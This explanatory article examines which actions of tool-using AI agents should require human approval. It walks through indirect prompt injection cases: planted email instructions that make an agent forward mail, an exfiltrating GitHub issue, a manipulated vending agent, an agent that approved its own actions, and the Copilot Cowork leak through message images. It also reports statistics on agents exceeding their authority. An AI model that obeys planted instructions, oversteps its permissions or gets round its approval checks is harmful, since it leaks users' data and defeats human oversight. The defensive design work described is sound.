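# Which actions of a tool-using AI agent should require human approval

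## Tool-using agents and why their actions are checked

A tool-using AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks for a person by operating other software. The model turns a request in ordinary language into a series of steps, such as searching a mailbox, editing a document, placing an order or changing code. Some of these steps are hard to undo and some affect other people, so most agents make an approval request before certain actions, which means they pause until a person allows or refuses the action.

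Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post by engineers who build tool-using agents, argues that human sign-off "scales poorly, erodes vigilance" and takes away the autonomy that makes an agent useful. But an agent that never asks for approval can send a confidential file to the wrong person before anyone notices. Designers have to choose which actions should require approval, and a sensible choice depends on how an agent works and what can go wrong inside it.

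### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. To let it act, a developer sends it the user's request with a list of tools, which are functions such as "send email", each with a description and the arguments it takes. As Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, the model then writes either a reply to the user or a tool call. A tool call is text in a fixed format that names a function and fills in its arguments. The surrounding application, not the model, executes the call or declines to. It then adds the result to the conversation and passes the whole conversation back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model writes a final reply.

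For example, an office worker named Alex might have an assistant with access to the company's email, files and chat. Alex asks it to summarize this week's emails about Project X and send the summary to Alex's manager. The application passes this request to the model, along with the developer's standing instructions and the list of tools. The model outputs a call to the email search function, with "Project X" as the search term. The application runs the search and adds the text of the emails it finds to the conversation. The model then outputs a call to the sending function, with the manager's address and the summary. The application sends the message and adds a confirmation to the conversation, and the model generates a reply telling Alex that the job is done.

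Like a payment or a deletion, sending the summary is a consequential action, meaning a tool call whose effects matter outside the conversation. Searching Alex's own mailbox changes nothing. The distinction is not perfectly clean, because a search of the public web can have effects that outsiders observe. Costa and colleagues give the example of a visit that shows up in a website's analytics. An approval request comes after the model proposes sending the email but before the application sends it, when Alex can still say no.

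### Indirect prompt injection

At every step, the application joins the developer's instructions, Alex's request and the seven emails into a single string of text, the model's context. Suppose a stranger wrote one of those emails and included a line telling the reader to ignore all earlier instructions and forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. Costa and colleagues use a nearly identical example. If the model complies, its next tool call carries out the stranger's instruction. In this attack, called an indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material the agent reads, and the model follows them. In a direct prompt injection, the person typing to the model supplies the hostile instruction.

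*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the underlying fault as a mismatch of authority. A web page's author has the right to decide what the page contains, but not to redefine the task of an agent that visits it. Similarly, anyone may email Alex, but doing so should not let them direct Alex's assistant.

A person can usually tell a message to summarize from an order to obey, but language models cannot do so reliably. Databases once had a similar problem. Websites used to paste whatever a visitor typed into an SQL database command, so a visitor who typed SQL could make the database run it. Programmers fixed this with parameterized queries, which set the structure of the command before adding the visitor's text, so the database never treats that text as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026)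 explains why the same fix does not work for language models. A parser can use SQL's grammar to tell code from data, but natural language has no such grammar, and training has taught models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'", the next piece of text that the model predicts from all the text before it. A recruiter's system for scoring job applications receives its instructions and the applicant's CV in the same form, so a hidden instruction in the CV to approve the candidate may work. David C thinks developers may never eliminate this problem as they eliminated SQL injection. He recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a system with privileges that an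 outsider can trick it into misusing.

Developers make prompt injection harder by training models to prioritize the user's instructions, marking outside text as data, and running separate detectors over incoming material. Test results on current models are good. The Decoder reports that attacks on Anthropic's Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 of the company's test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a failure rate of about 0.05% against direct attacks from an automated attacker and 3.77% against indirect ones, which arrive through emails, files, web pages and tool results. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the model's successor, GPT-6 Astra, is significantly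 more robust still.

Even a low attack success rate leaves an agent vulnerable to an attacker who can keep trying, and anyone can send messages to an email address. Narisetty and colleagues cite figures for an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.5, working as a coding agent. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. They also cite work in which attackers who knew the defense and adapted to it succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of twelve published defenses. The original tests of those defenses had mostly shown attack success rates near zero. A score on a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence of how a system will fare against an attacker who studies it first. OpenAI wrote in December 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

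Attackers have also moved beyond crude commands. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a 2025 email that reads like routine office correspondence about a restructuring. It lists action items, mentions in passing that the recipient's assistant has full authorization to retrieve employee profiles, and asks the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system" at a public web address. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails. A filter that looks for suspicious phrases would find little in such a message, because detecting the attack requires knowing that the claimed authorization is false. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda has found real phishing emails designed to manipulate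 both the human recipient and an AI assistant.

Because the model may follow a planted instruction, David C advises developers to focus on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. Requiring human approval for an action is one such safeguard.

### Harm to confidentiality and harm to integrity

An agent's actions can cause two kinds of harm that call for different protection. A confidentiality harm occurs when data reaches someone who should not have it, and an integrity harm occurs when someone with no authority over the agent steers what it does.

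Integrity and confidentiality harms often occur together. Microsoft describes an attack on coding assistants connected to GitHub, a site where programmers keep code in public and private repositories. A stranger posts an "issue", a public request attached to a project, asking for information from a private repository to be added as a comment. An assistant working for someone with access to both repositories reads the issue, fetches the private material and publishes it. The attack harms integrity because the stranger steers the agent, and confidentiality because the agent makes private material public.

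Each can also occur alone. OpenAI ran an autonomous vending machine agent, Vendy, in one of its offices. TechRepublic reports that the company's automated attacker got Vendy to cut its prices, cancel an order that someone else had placed, and sell for 50 cents an item worth over $100. The attacker did this damage entirely by directing Vendy's actions, without learning any secrets.

Microsoft gives an example of the opposite case, again involving Alex. A colleague, Priya, has emailed Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Another colleague, Marco, is not allowed to see the figures early but has written to Alex out of curiosity. When Alex tells the assistant to deal with the unanswered emails, it reads both messages and sends Marco a helpful reply that includes Priya's numbers. Confidential data has gone to the wrong person, even though Marco planted no instruction and tricked nobody.

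A check for untrustworthy senders would not have prevented this leak, because Priya and Marco are genuine colleagues. Preventing it requires knowing who may read the sales figures. For the vending machine's owner, the relevant fact was instead where the request for a 50-cent price came from, and a list of permitted readers would not have helped. OpenAI's security team uses a related distinction between a source, through which an attacker can influence the system, and a sink, a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. For data, a sink is typically a place where the data leaves the agent, such as an email or a web request, and Marco's case has a sink but no attacker.

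### Three reasons for asking a person

In the security literature, the most discussed reason for requiring approval is to stop attacks. If a planted instruction makes the agent try to forward Alex's mail to an unknown address, an approval request gives Alex the chance to notice the address and refuse.

People also approve actions to catch the model's own mistakes. Costa and colleagues note that even when all the data is trustworthy, models misread the user's intention or make unnecessary tool calls, and the consequences can resemble those of an attack. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) considers the request "Give Sarah a $500 bonus" at a company where two employees match the name. An agent that picks one of them may pay the wrong person, even with no attacker involved.

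Many such errors concern how far the user's permission extends. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) considers an agent told to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. Moving a thumbnail image to the trash, where the user can recover it for 30 days, is a reasonable reading of the request, but the request does not clearly cover deleting it permanently. Pochampally tested ten models on 156 short scenarios involving choices like this. Every model stopped to ask less often when it had to carry out the task with tools than when it only judged a proposed action, and for one model the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. On separate cases where a written policy settled the answer, three of the models scored between 97.3% and 100%. This supports using explicit rules over the model's discretion, but it does not establish what the rules should say. People also find the line hard to draw, as the three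 human annotators all agreed on only 79 of the 156 scenarios.

Agents make mistakes of this kind even when no one is attacking them. Pochampally cites AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks based on 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority. The share of runs in which agents overstepped ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%, and ordinary pressure caused this more often than prompt injection did. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes that newer model as much less likely than recent ones to take hard-to-reverse actions or exceed the boundaries it has been given.

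An organization may also want a person to be answerable for certain decisions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lists compliance with safety, regulatory or ethical standards, along with defense against attacks, as a common reason for requesting approval. Suppose Alex's assistant has prepared a letter dismissing an employee. Even if the personnel files are genuine, no outsider has interfered, and the model has understood the request perfectly, the company may still insist that a named manager approve the letter, so that someone has made the decision and can be called on to justify it. Better models and better security weaken the other two reasons for requesting approval, but not this one.

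A rule can serve one of these purposes and fail another. If the application asks Alex for approval only when an outsider's text could have influenced a tool call, it will stop the stranger's email from causing the agent to forward anything. But if Alex asks for an old folder to be cleared and no outside text is involved, the model can delete the wrong one without asking. A rule that sends every dismissal letter to a manager does not keep the sales figures from Marco. Kolluri and colleagues, who advocate tracking data through an agent, acknowledge that such tracking can replace human approval for security purposes but cannot rule out errors such as hallucinations and misread requests.

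### What should trigger an approval request

An application could decide when to ask for approval based on the kind of action, the recipient, or the path of the data, meaning where the content of a tool call and the instructions behind it came from, and who may read the result. A rule that covers all outgoing email would stop the reply to Marco, along with every harmless reply that Alex's assistant writes. A rule that covers only recipients outside the company would let it through, because Marco is a colleague. Some products have gone further and exempted messages that an agent sends to its own user. A rule based on the path of the data would stop the reply because it draws on an email that Marco isn't allowed to read, but would let the assistant answer him freely about anything he is allowed to see.

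The same idea applies to attacks. David C relays a simple version from a public discussion among developers: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant that has just read a stranger's email would then have no more power over Alex's mailbox than the stranger has. To enforce this rule, the application needs labels that stay attached to data as the agent copies, summarizes and combines it.

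In these cases, the path of the data is more informative than the other two triggers, but it is unclear how far it can replace them. It would not have helped with the wrongly deleted folder, because the request came from Alex and no data went to anyone. Only a rule based on the type of action, in this case deletion, would have made the agent pause.

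## Approval by type of action and by recipient

Most products already use the type of action to decide when to ask for approval. Their developers sort actions in advance by what they do or whom they reach, and the application asks when a proposed tool call falls into a sensitive category. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 widely used coding, computer-use and enterprise agents as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask for approval during a task. They relied on public sources such as product documentation, so they may have missed safeguards that companies do not disclose.

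### How products sort actions

The simplest rule is a list, written by a user or developer, of the tools an agent may use freely, those that need approval and those it may never use. Among the products that Wang and colleagues examined, GitHub's command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI, has settings that allow or deny individual tools, and Anthropic's Claude Code has a blocklist of commands. Rules for Google's Gemini CLI can also depend on the arguments of a tool call. Such a rule could let an agent pay bills under $50 without asking but require approval for larger ones.

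*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes how an application can combine such lists. The application first checks a proposed call against the deny rules and blocks any match. It then checks the allow rules and runs any match without asking. Because it checks the deny rules first, it blocks a call that matches both lists. Calls that match neither list go to a person for approval, including calls to tools that nobody thought to classify.

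A common way to decide which tools belong on which list is to separate tools that only read from tools that write, meaning that they change or send something. *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026), a guide to Microsoft's office agent from the security company PromptArmor, applies this distinction to plugins. It recommends that organizations that want to balance usefulness against risk block plugins that write to outside services. The distinction is easy to apply, although web searches are harder to classify because they retrieve information but outsiders can observe the queries.

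Huang and Zhou classify actions by reversibility (whether anyone can undo them) and impact (how much damage they would do if wrong). Renaming a draft is easy to undo and would do little damage if wrong, while a large payment to the wrong account is costly and hard to recover. Using only a few broad classes delays many safe actions, but dividing them into many narrow ones makes the classification burdensome to keep up to date.

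Other rules depend on the recipient of an action. An email rule might allow messages to colleagues but hold those to outside addresses for approval. Coding agents apply the same idea to network connections. Claude Code can limit its sandbox, an isolated environment for running commands, to approved hosts, and OpenAI's Codex starts with network access off. Codex runs commands inside its sandbox without asking and requests approval when a command would cross the boundary. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that a similar arrangement cut Claude Code's approval requests by 84%.

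### What the person approves

The products in the survey differ in how much a single approval covers. Most ask about one command or tool call at a time.

| What one approval covers | Examples from Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|
| One command or call | Claude Code (shell commands), Manus (terminal commands), ChatGPT Actions (calls to outside services) |
| A change to a file | Claude Code, which shows the old and new text for comparison |
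| A plan or a finished piece of work | Devin, which asks about its plan and later about the completed code |
| Wider permissions | Gemini CLI and Codex, when a task needs more than the current limits allow |
| A whole session | Copilot CLI, which can take permissions for the session in advance |

A request to approve a single command is precise but often hard to judge. Many products show only the raw command, which most people other than programmers cannot read. By default, ChatGPT Actions and Manus ask whether to allow an action and give almost no context. Reviewing a file edit or a plan gives people much more information, but Wang and colleagues found these forms of approval less common.

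A person asked for approval can usually allow or refuse the action, and can often have the choice remembered. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets developers offer the option to edit a call before it runs. In Copilot Cowork, choosing "Don't ask again" skips the request for similar actions in the current conversation, according to Microsoft. Claude Code's "always allow" can last longer. Each use of these options widens what the agent may do without asking, and Wang and colleagues found only two systems, Cursor's administrator policy and OpenClaw, with any support for narrowing those permissions again. PromptArmor advises organizations to prohibit "Don't ask again" for sending email, posting in Teams, scheduling meetings and changing files, so that the agent has to request approval each time.

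### A model that judges each action

Some actions do not fit a fixed category. A click on a web page might open a menu or buy a plane ticket. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by adding a second model. Magentic-UI is an open-source research prototype from Microsoft that browses the web, runs code and handles files while a person supervises. Each action it proposes passes through a component called the action guard before it is carried out.

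The developers mark every kind of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the application asks the user. Scrolling a page never is, so the application goes ahead. Clicking a button may be, and in that case the application passes the proposed click, along with the history of the task, to a language model that acts as a judge. The developers instruct the judge to consider four criteria:

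- whether the action has potential real-world consequences for the user's safety or security
- whether it could cause changes that are irreversible or take complex steps to undo
- whether it affects data integrity, privacy or significant system state
- whether it could affect other users or outside parties in any impactful way

The judge should require approval if the answer to any of these questions is yes, or if it is unsure. In the instructions' examples, clicking a button that submits a form, sends an email or makes a purchase needs approval, as does typing potentially sensitive information, but entering an ordinary search query does not.

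Unlike a fixed list of tools, a judge can distinguish opening a menu from making a purchase, but its answers are less certain. Wang and colleagues object that using one language model to guard another creates a circular dependency, because text that manipulates the agent may also manipulate the judge. The history that Magentic-UI's judge reads may well include such text.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the system on 24 adversarial scenarios, and none of the attacks worked in the default configuration. This result can't be attributed to the action guard alone, because the agent also ran in a sandbox and used a separate browser without the user's logins. The developers then switched off the protections in an experimental version running GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Planted instructions caused this version to leak private keys. They even caused it to log in to its own interface and approve its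 own actions, and an approval request gives little protection if the agent can do that.

The same researchers watched 12 people use Magentic-UI for an hour each. Six thought adding an item to a shopping cart was too low-risk to need approval, while four specifically wanted to approve payments. Two preferred more requests than necessary, to be sure that nothing important happened without them. Four wanted a third choice besides yes and no. The participants were few and already familiar with agents, but they disagreed enough to suggest that no single threshold would suit everyone.

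### What these rules do well

Fixed rules take almost no time to apply and need no second model, because the application only compares a tool's name, an argument or an address with a list. A person can also read a rule and predict what it will do. Wang and colleagues give the example of a rule that lets an agent read files in one project folder, which leaves no doubt about which files are covered. By contrast, a model's judgment of whether opening a system's password file is relevant to fixing a web application depends on guesses about the user's setup and tolerance for risk. Fixed rules also leave a clear record of why the application allowed or blocked an action.

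These advantages depend on software outside the model enforcing the rule. Several products let users write rules in ordinary language in a file that the agent's model reads. Such rules are easy to write, but the model may instead follow a planted instruction that contradicts them.

A fixed rule can make approval unnecessary for some actions by blocking them. According to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions*, Cowork cannot delete files or folders in OneDrive or SharePoint, the company's storage services, so it cannot delete anything there even if it misinterprets a request to tidy a folder.

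Rules of this kind also need no labels, so a company can apply them on the day it installs the agent, without first recording who wrote an email or who may see the sales figures. Wang and colleagues found eight academic papers that propose labeling data or tools by trust, but none of the 21 products they examined offers such labels to its users. They doubt that the effort of labeling fully explains this, because the designs that require the least effort have not been widely adopted either. They suggest that people readily judge whether an individual action is risky but do not naturally think of data sources as trusted or untrusted. This is plausible, but they ran no user study to test it.

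### The Copilot Cowork case

Copilot Cowork sends email, posts in Microsoft's workplace chat program Teams, schedules meetings and manages files, using its user's permissions. In the documentation for the preview version, Microsoft wrote that Cowork asks for permission before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or posting a Teams message. In May 2026, PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reported that Cowork sent messages without approval when the recipient was the user running it. Users had no setting to change this.

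Letting Alex's assistant send messages to Alex without approval spares Alex from approving a morning summary every day, but it can also let an attacker extract data. A message can contain an image stored on an outside website. When the user opens the message, the mail or chat program may request the image, and that request can carry data to whoever runs the site. An attacker could therefore plant instructions in something the agent reads, telling it to send the user a message containing such an image.

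The testers reported that the attack succeeded in all five trials, regardless of how the user worded the request. Five trials of one attack are too little evidence to estimate how often real attackers would succeed, but they do show that the exemption was unsafe. Watching the agent would not have helped much, because Cowork's activity display never showed the content of the message. Cowork also lets users schedule recurring tasks, which can run when nobody is watching.

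PromptArmor attributes the risk to the design of the whole system rather than to a specific bug. Sending users a note and displaying a picture are each harmless alone. The leak came from connecting the two in a system that also had access to the user's files. In a short comment on the case, *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, Willison (2026) calls keeping agents from leaking data to attackers the biggest continuing challenge in designing them.

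Microsoft says Cowork has since become generally available for work and school accounts and is in preview for personal accounts. Microsoft's *Application card* for Cowork calls action approval the product's "primary safety mechanism" and again lists sending emails and posting messages among the actions that require it. The company's current FAQ describes approval in much the same way. Neither document mentions an exemption for messages to oneself, so it is unclear whether Microsoft removed the exemption or never documented it. Microsoft did fix a separate flaw in Cowork's sandbox. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* dates the report of that flaw to June 2026 and the confirmed mitigation to August 19.

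### Recipients and observers

The exemption was based on the assumption that only the named recipient could learn anything from the message. The recipient was trustworthy, but the owner of an outside website could see part of the message's contents. Whether a note to oneself stayed private depended on how Outlook and Teams handled images, which a rule based only on the address doesn't account for.

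Microsoft could close this route by preventing messages from loading outside images. The rule would then be safe until some other feature contacted an outside server. Many chat programs, for example, fetch a linked page to display a preview, so the site's owner may receive a request before anyone clicks. PromptArmor had already found that these previews can carry data out of an agent.

Information can also reach people other than the named recipient without any hidden request. A post in a Teams channel stays in the channel's history, where people who join later may be able to read it. Moving a file has no recipient, but PromptArmor's guide warns that an agent reorganizing folders can move sensitive material to a place with looser permissions. *When Your AI Assistant Follows the Wrong Instructions* (Heil, 2026) reports a demonstration in which Cowork saved its output to the user's own storage.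 This broke no guardrail, but an outsider who had gained access to that storage could read the output.

Removing the exemption might not have stopped the leak, because Alex would naturally approve a message addressed to Alex. For Alex to refuse, the approval request would need to show that opening the message would contact an outside site, and Alex would need to understand why that mattered. Under a rule based on data flow, the application would instead check whether everyone who can observe the message is allowed to read the data in it.

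### Harmless messages that wait for approval

Rules based on action type or recipient can also require approval when there is little need for it. Suppose Alex tells the assistant to let Priya know that Thursday's meeting has moved to three o'clock. The assistant writes one line using only Alex's request. The message contains no confidential data, and no outsider has influenced it. Under Microsoft's documented approval rule, Cowork still shows Alex a draft and waits, because sending email is a sensitive action. Magentic-UI's judge would probably also require approval, since its instructions give sending an email as an example of an action that needs it. Alex might catch a wrong time in the draft, but there is no leak or attack for the review to prevent.

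Exempting messages to colleagues from approval would let the agent send Priya's note without asking, but also the reply that gives Marco the sales figures. A rule based only on the type of action and the class of recipient cannot treat the two messages differently. Listing people by name does not solve the problem either, because Marco may also need to know about the meeting.

Needless approval requests can also make useful ones less effective. After approving several notes about meetings, Alex may reasonably choose "Don't ask again". If Cowork treats the reply to Marco as a similar action, it will then send the sales figures without asking. Approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests without reading them, can lead to the same result even if Alex never chooses that option.

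To tell the two messages apart, the application needs information about the data in them. Cowork already has some of this information. Organizations that use Microsoft 365 can attach sensitivity labels to files and emails, and Microsoft says that Cowork shows these labels and the highest one for the conversation. But in the same document, Microsoft describes approval requests only in terms of the action and its risk level.

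## Labels that follow data through an agent

A sensitivity label on Priya's email does little good if the assistant copies the sales figures into a reply without it. Alex has permission to open the email, but that permission doesn't govern where the figures go next. Dorothy Denning pointed out in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) that most access controls of the time had the same gap, because they restricted who could open a file but not where its information could go afterwards. Information-flow control closes this gap by attaching labels to data, carrying them to everything derived from it, and checking them before anyone uses or releases the result.

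### The order and the join

Denning's model starts with a set of labels and a relation between them, "may flow to". Researchers now usually write this relation as ⊑, so "public ⊑ secret" means that software may copy public data into a secret file. The relation has three properties:

- Data may always flow to a place with the same label.
- If A ⊑ B and B ⊑ C, then A ⊑ C. Otherwise a program could do in two permitted copies what the rules forbid in one.
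- If A ⊑ B and B ⊑ A, then A and B are the same label, because keeping both would serve no purpose.

Data cannot flow in either direction between some pairs of labels. In a system that holds medical, financial and criminal records, for example, medical data cannot enter a purely financial file, and financial data cannot enter a purely medical one.

When a program combines data, the result needs a label too. The join of two labels, written A ⊔ B, is the least restrictive label to which both may flow. If the join were less strict than either source, a program could remove the label from a secret number by adding zero to it. Because the join is the least restrictive such label, data labeled A ⊔ B may flow anywhere that A and B may each flow. For a file that mixes medical and financial data, the join lists both categories.

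A finite set of labels with this order, a join for every pair and a lowest label is called a lattice. The label of a result then doesn't depend on the sequence in which the software combined the sources, so an agent can keep a running label and update it one message at a time.

Costa and colleagues describe four kinds of labels for agents:

| Kind of label | Permitted direction of flow | Join of two labels |
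|---|---|---|
| Public or secret | From public to secret | Secret if either source is secret |
| Trusted or untrusted | From trusted to untrusted | Untrusted if either source is untrusted |
| Set of permitted readers | From a larger set to a smaller one inside it | Intersection: people who may read both sources |
| Set of possible writers | From a smaller set to a larger one that contains it | Union: people who could have written either source |

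When data is combined, its confidentiality label lists only the people allowed to read every source, while its integrity label lists everyone who may have written any of them. For example, if A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text that draws on both. If the same sets list the possible writers, any of the four could have contributed to the combined text.

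An untrusted label means that someone the organization does not trust could have written the text, which may still be true and harmless. An agent usually tracks both confidentiality and integrity, and takes the join of each separately. A summary that draws on a secret, trusted report and a public, untrusted web page is therefore secret and untrusted.

### The reply to Marco, with the sets written out

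Microsoft uses reader sets to show how an agent could avoid leaking the sales figures. Priya's email has the readers {Alex, Priya}, and Marco's has the readers {Alex, Marco}. Once the assistant has read both, its reply gets the label

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

Marco is not in this set, so the assistant must not send the reply to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco on the first email, its readers would have been {Alex, Priya, Marco}, and the calculation would become

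{Alex, Priya, Marco} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Marco}.

The assistant could then answer Marco without asking Alex. The action and the recipient are the same in both versions, and only the readers of the source have changed.

Under the same rule, even a short note thanking Priya for the preview would need Alex's approval, because Priya isn't in the set {Alex} either. The assistant has read Marco's email, which Priya isn't allowed to see, and the software can't rule out that the note contains information from it. Whether a message needs approval can also depend on the order of the agent's steps. If the assistant had answered Priya before opening Marco's email, the label would still have been {Alex, Priya}, and the note could have gone out without approval.

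### How the context label rises

Costa and colleagues built an agent called FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System), which extends the ordinary agent loop with labels. Its basic procedure is taint tracking, in which a restrictive label spreads to everything that the labeled data may have influenced. The simplest version works as follows:

1. The conversation begins with the developer's instructions and the user's request. Both normally have the lowest label, trusted and public, and so does the context label.
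2. A tool returns a result with a label attached. One label can cover the whole result, or separate fields can have their own.
3. The software adds the result to the conversation and replaces the context label with the join of its old value and the result's label.
4. The software passes the conversation to the model. Whatever the model writes next, whether a tool call or an answer to the user, inherits the context label.
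5. If the model has proposed a tool call, the choice of tool and every argument have that label. The software checks them against a policy before running the call.
6. The result of the call gets the join of the call's labels and the labels of any stored data that the tool read. Any data that the tool wrote gets the same label. The loop then returns to step 3.

Suppose Alex's company labels mail from colleagues as trusted and mail from outside as untrusted. The context label then changes like this:

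| What the model has just read | Label of that item | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Alex's request | Trusted, everyone | Trusted, everyone |
| Priya's email | Trusted, {Alex, Priya} | Trusted, {Alex, Priya} |
| Marco's email | Trusted, {Alex, Marco} | Trusted, {Alex} |
| A stranger's email | Untrusted, {Alex, the stranger} | Untrusted, {Alex} |

Microsoft and GitHub have added an experimental version of this mechanism to Copilot CLI. The program updates its context label whenever a tool result arrives and attaches the label to later tool calls. So far it enforces policies only for selected GitHub tools.

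Without the labels on stored data in step 6, private data can lose its private label when one tool stores it and another reads it back. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent with one tool that may send private messages and another that returns sent messages labeled as public. The agent could send a private note to its own user, read it back from the sent folder, and then treat the contents as public.

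Memory that lasts between sessions creates the same problem. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that saves a confidential revenue forecast on Monday and retrieves it for a report three days later. If the software keeps labels only while a session runs, the forecast comes back without its label. The software must store the label with the memory and restore both.

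### Why everything the model has read counts

In an ordinary program, the code shows which inputs affect a result. If a line multiplies a by b, the result depends on a and b and not on another variable d. Taint tracking uses these dependencies to follow data through conventional software. A language model's code doesn't show such dependencies, because the model computes its output from the whole context at once. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) states that any input token may influence any output token.

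Comparing an output with its sources does not always show which of them influenced it. Cai and colleagues describe a web page with a hidden instruction to rewrite a confidential patient note in polished language and include it in a memo. The memo reveals the patient's diagnosis and treatment without repeating the note's wording, so a search for copied text finds nothing. A source can also influence an action without contributing any content to it. If an agent runs a certain tool whenever an email contains the word "urgent", the email determines whether the tool runs, even if none of its text appears in the tool call.

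*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), a study of attacks that spread from one agent to another, notes that no procedure can correctly determine in every case whether a text materially influenced a model's later decisions. Its proposed defense therefore labels everything a model writes after reading contaminated material as contaminated. Only a procedure outside the model can remove the label, because an attacker's text might persuade the model to remove it.

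Costa and colleagues make the same conservative assumption in FIDES's basic loop, so one untrusted email marks the rest of the session as untrusted. Suppose Alex, after the last row of the table, asks the assistant to send Priya the note about Thursday's meeting. The message needs nothing from the stranger's email, but it still gets the label "untrusted, {Alex}". Reading trusted material afterward doesn't help, because a join never removes a restriction. In a new session, the same message would have only the label of Alex's request.

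Denning described forerunners of the context label in two earlier systems. ADEPT, a time-sharing system with military-style classification levels, gave each running process a class based on all the files it had opened. Rotenberg's Privacy Restriction Processor based the class on everything a process had read. In both systems, the class of a process could rise but never fall.

Security researchers call the resulting buildup of unnecessary restrictions label creep. Kolluri and colleagues note that an agent's context label can quickly become too restrictive to be useful. If the software asks for approval whenever a label is too restrictive, label creep brings back the needless requests that labels were meant to remove.

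Two measurements suggest how often the conservative assumption is wrong for a single model call. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied programs that fill gaps in a prompt with data and send it to a model. In code from 2,103 groups of related open-source repositories, 12–14% of the inputs had no visible effect on the output. In *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) built a set of 3,465 questions about pairs of news articles, one trusted and one not. The conservative label was stricter than necessary for 647 of the questions, or 19%. The share is probably higher in long agent sessions, because a programmer chooses the inputs to a prompt for a purpose, while an agent's context also contains material left over from earlier steps.

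### Removing what did not matter

Siddiqui and colleagues try to reduce label creep by keeping only the labels of sources that influenced the answer. In one of their examples, a user asks how many people live in New York City, and a web search returns a trusted page that gives about 8.4 million and an untrusted page that gives around 8 million. The trusted page is enough to answer the question, so the answer does not need an untrusted label.

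Their method, permissive propagation, first runs the model on all the documents and records its answer. It then leaves out the documents with more restrictive labels and measures how well the rest still predict that answer. If x is the request, y the answer, C the full set of documents and C′ the reduced set, the method accepts C′ when

U(y | x, C) − U(y | x, C′) ≤ λ.

Here U is negative perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts the answer, and λ is the largest loss the designer will tolerate. The system then discards the original answer, runs the model again on C′ alone, and returns the new answer with the label of C′.

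The second run protects against mistakes in the first. The comparison is a heuristic, and planted text can mislead it. If the method wrongly leaves out an important document, the new answer may be worse, but it won't contain anything from that document, so the mistake doesn't weaken security.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on 40 short agent conversations, 20 of which allowed a less restrictive label. With the smaller of two Llama-2 models, the method found that label in 17 of the 20 (85%). The success rate was 45% when they instead asked the same model which sources it had used. On the news questions, permissive propagation improved about 57% of the labels that could be improved. On artificial records, it found exactly the right sets of documents for 86% of the questions, each of which had about 16,000 possible combinations. The agent test is too small to show how well the method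 would work in a real office, and Llama-2 is far behind current models.

Permissive propagation also needs extra model calls, which Zhong and colleagues estimate at 16 to 64 for a typical lattice with four to six levels. An attacker can add distracting material that stops the system from improving a label. This leaks nothing but makes the agent less useful.

Zhong and colleagues' own system, RTBAS, makes its estimate before the model chooses its next action. A component called a screener picks out the parts of the conversation that seem relevant, and the software joins their labels. It then blanks out every passage whose label may not flow to the joined label. The model proposes a tool call using only what remains, and the software asks the user to confirm the call if its label breaks the policy.

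They built two screeners. One is a second language model that reads the conversation and names the relevant parts. The other uses attention, the weights that determine how strongly a model draws on each earlier piece of text. A small neural network learns from these weights which passages an output depends on, and it was right 81% of the time on test data. As with permissive propagation, the model has too little information if a screener misses something, and including too much leads to unnecessary confirmations.

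Zhong and colleagues tested RTBAS on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, office and Slack tasks in which attackers plant instructions. RTBAS stopped every attack that violated the policy. An instruction in one document got past the tracking because the document was wrongly labeled as trusted from the start, an error no label-based system can correct. Under attack, RTBAS completed nearly as many tasks as an undefended agent. Without attacks, task completion fell by 10% with the language-model screener and 7.4% with the attention screener.

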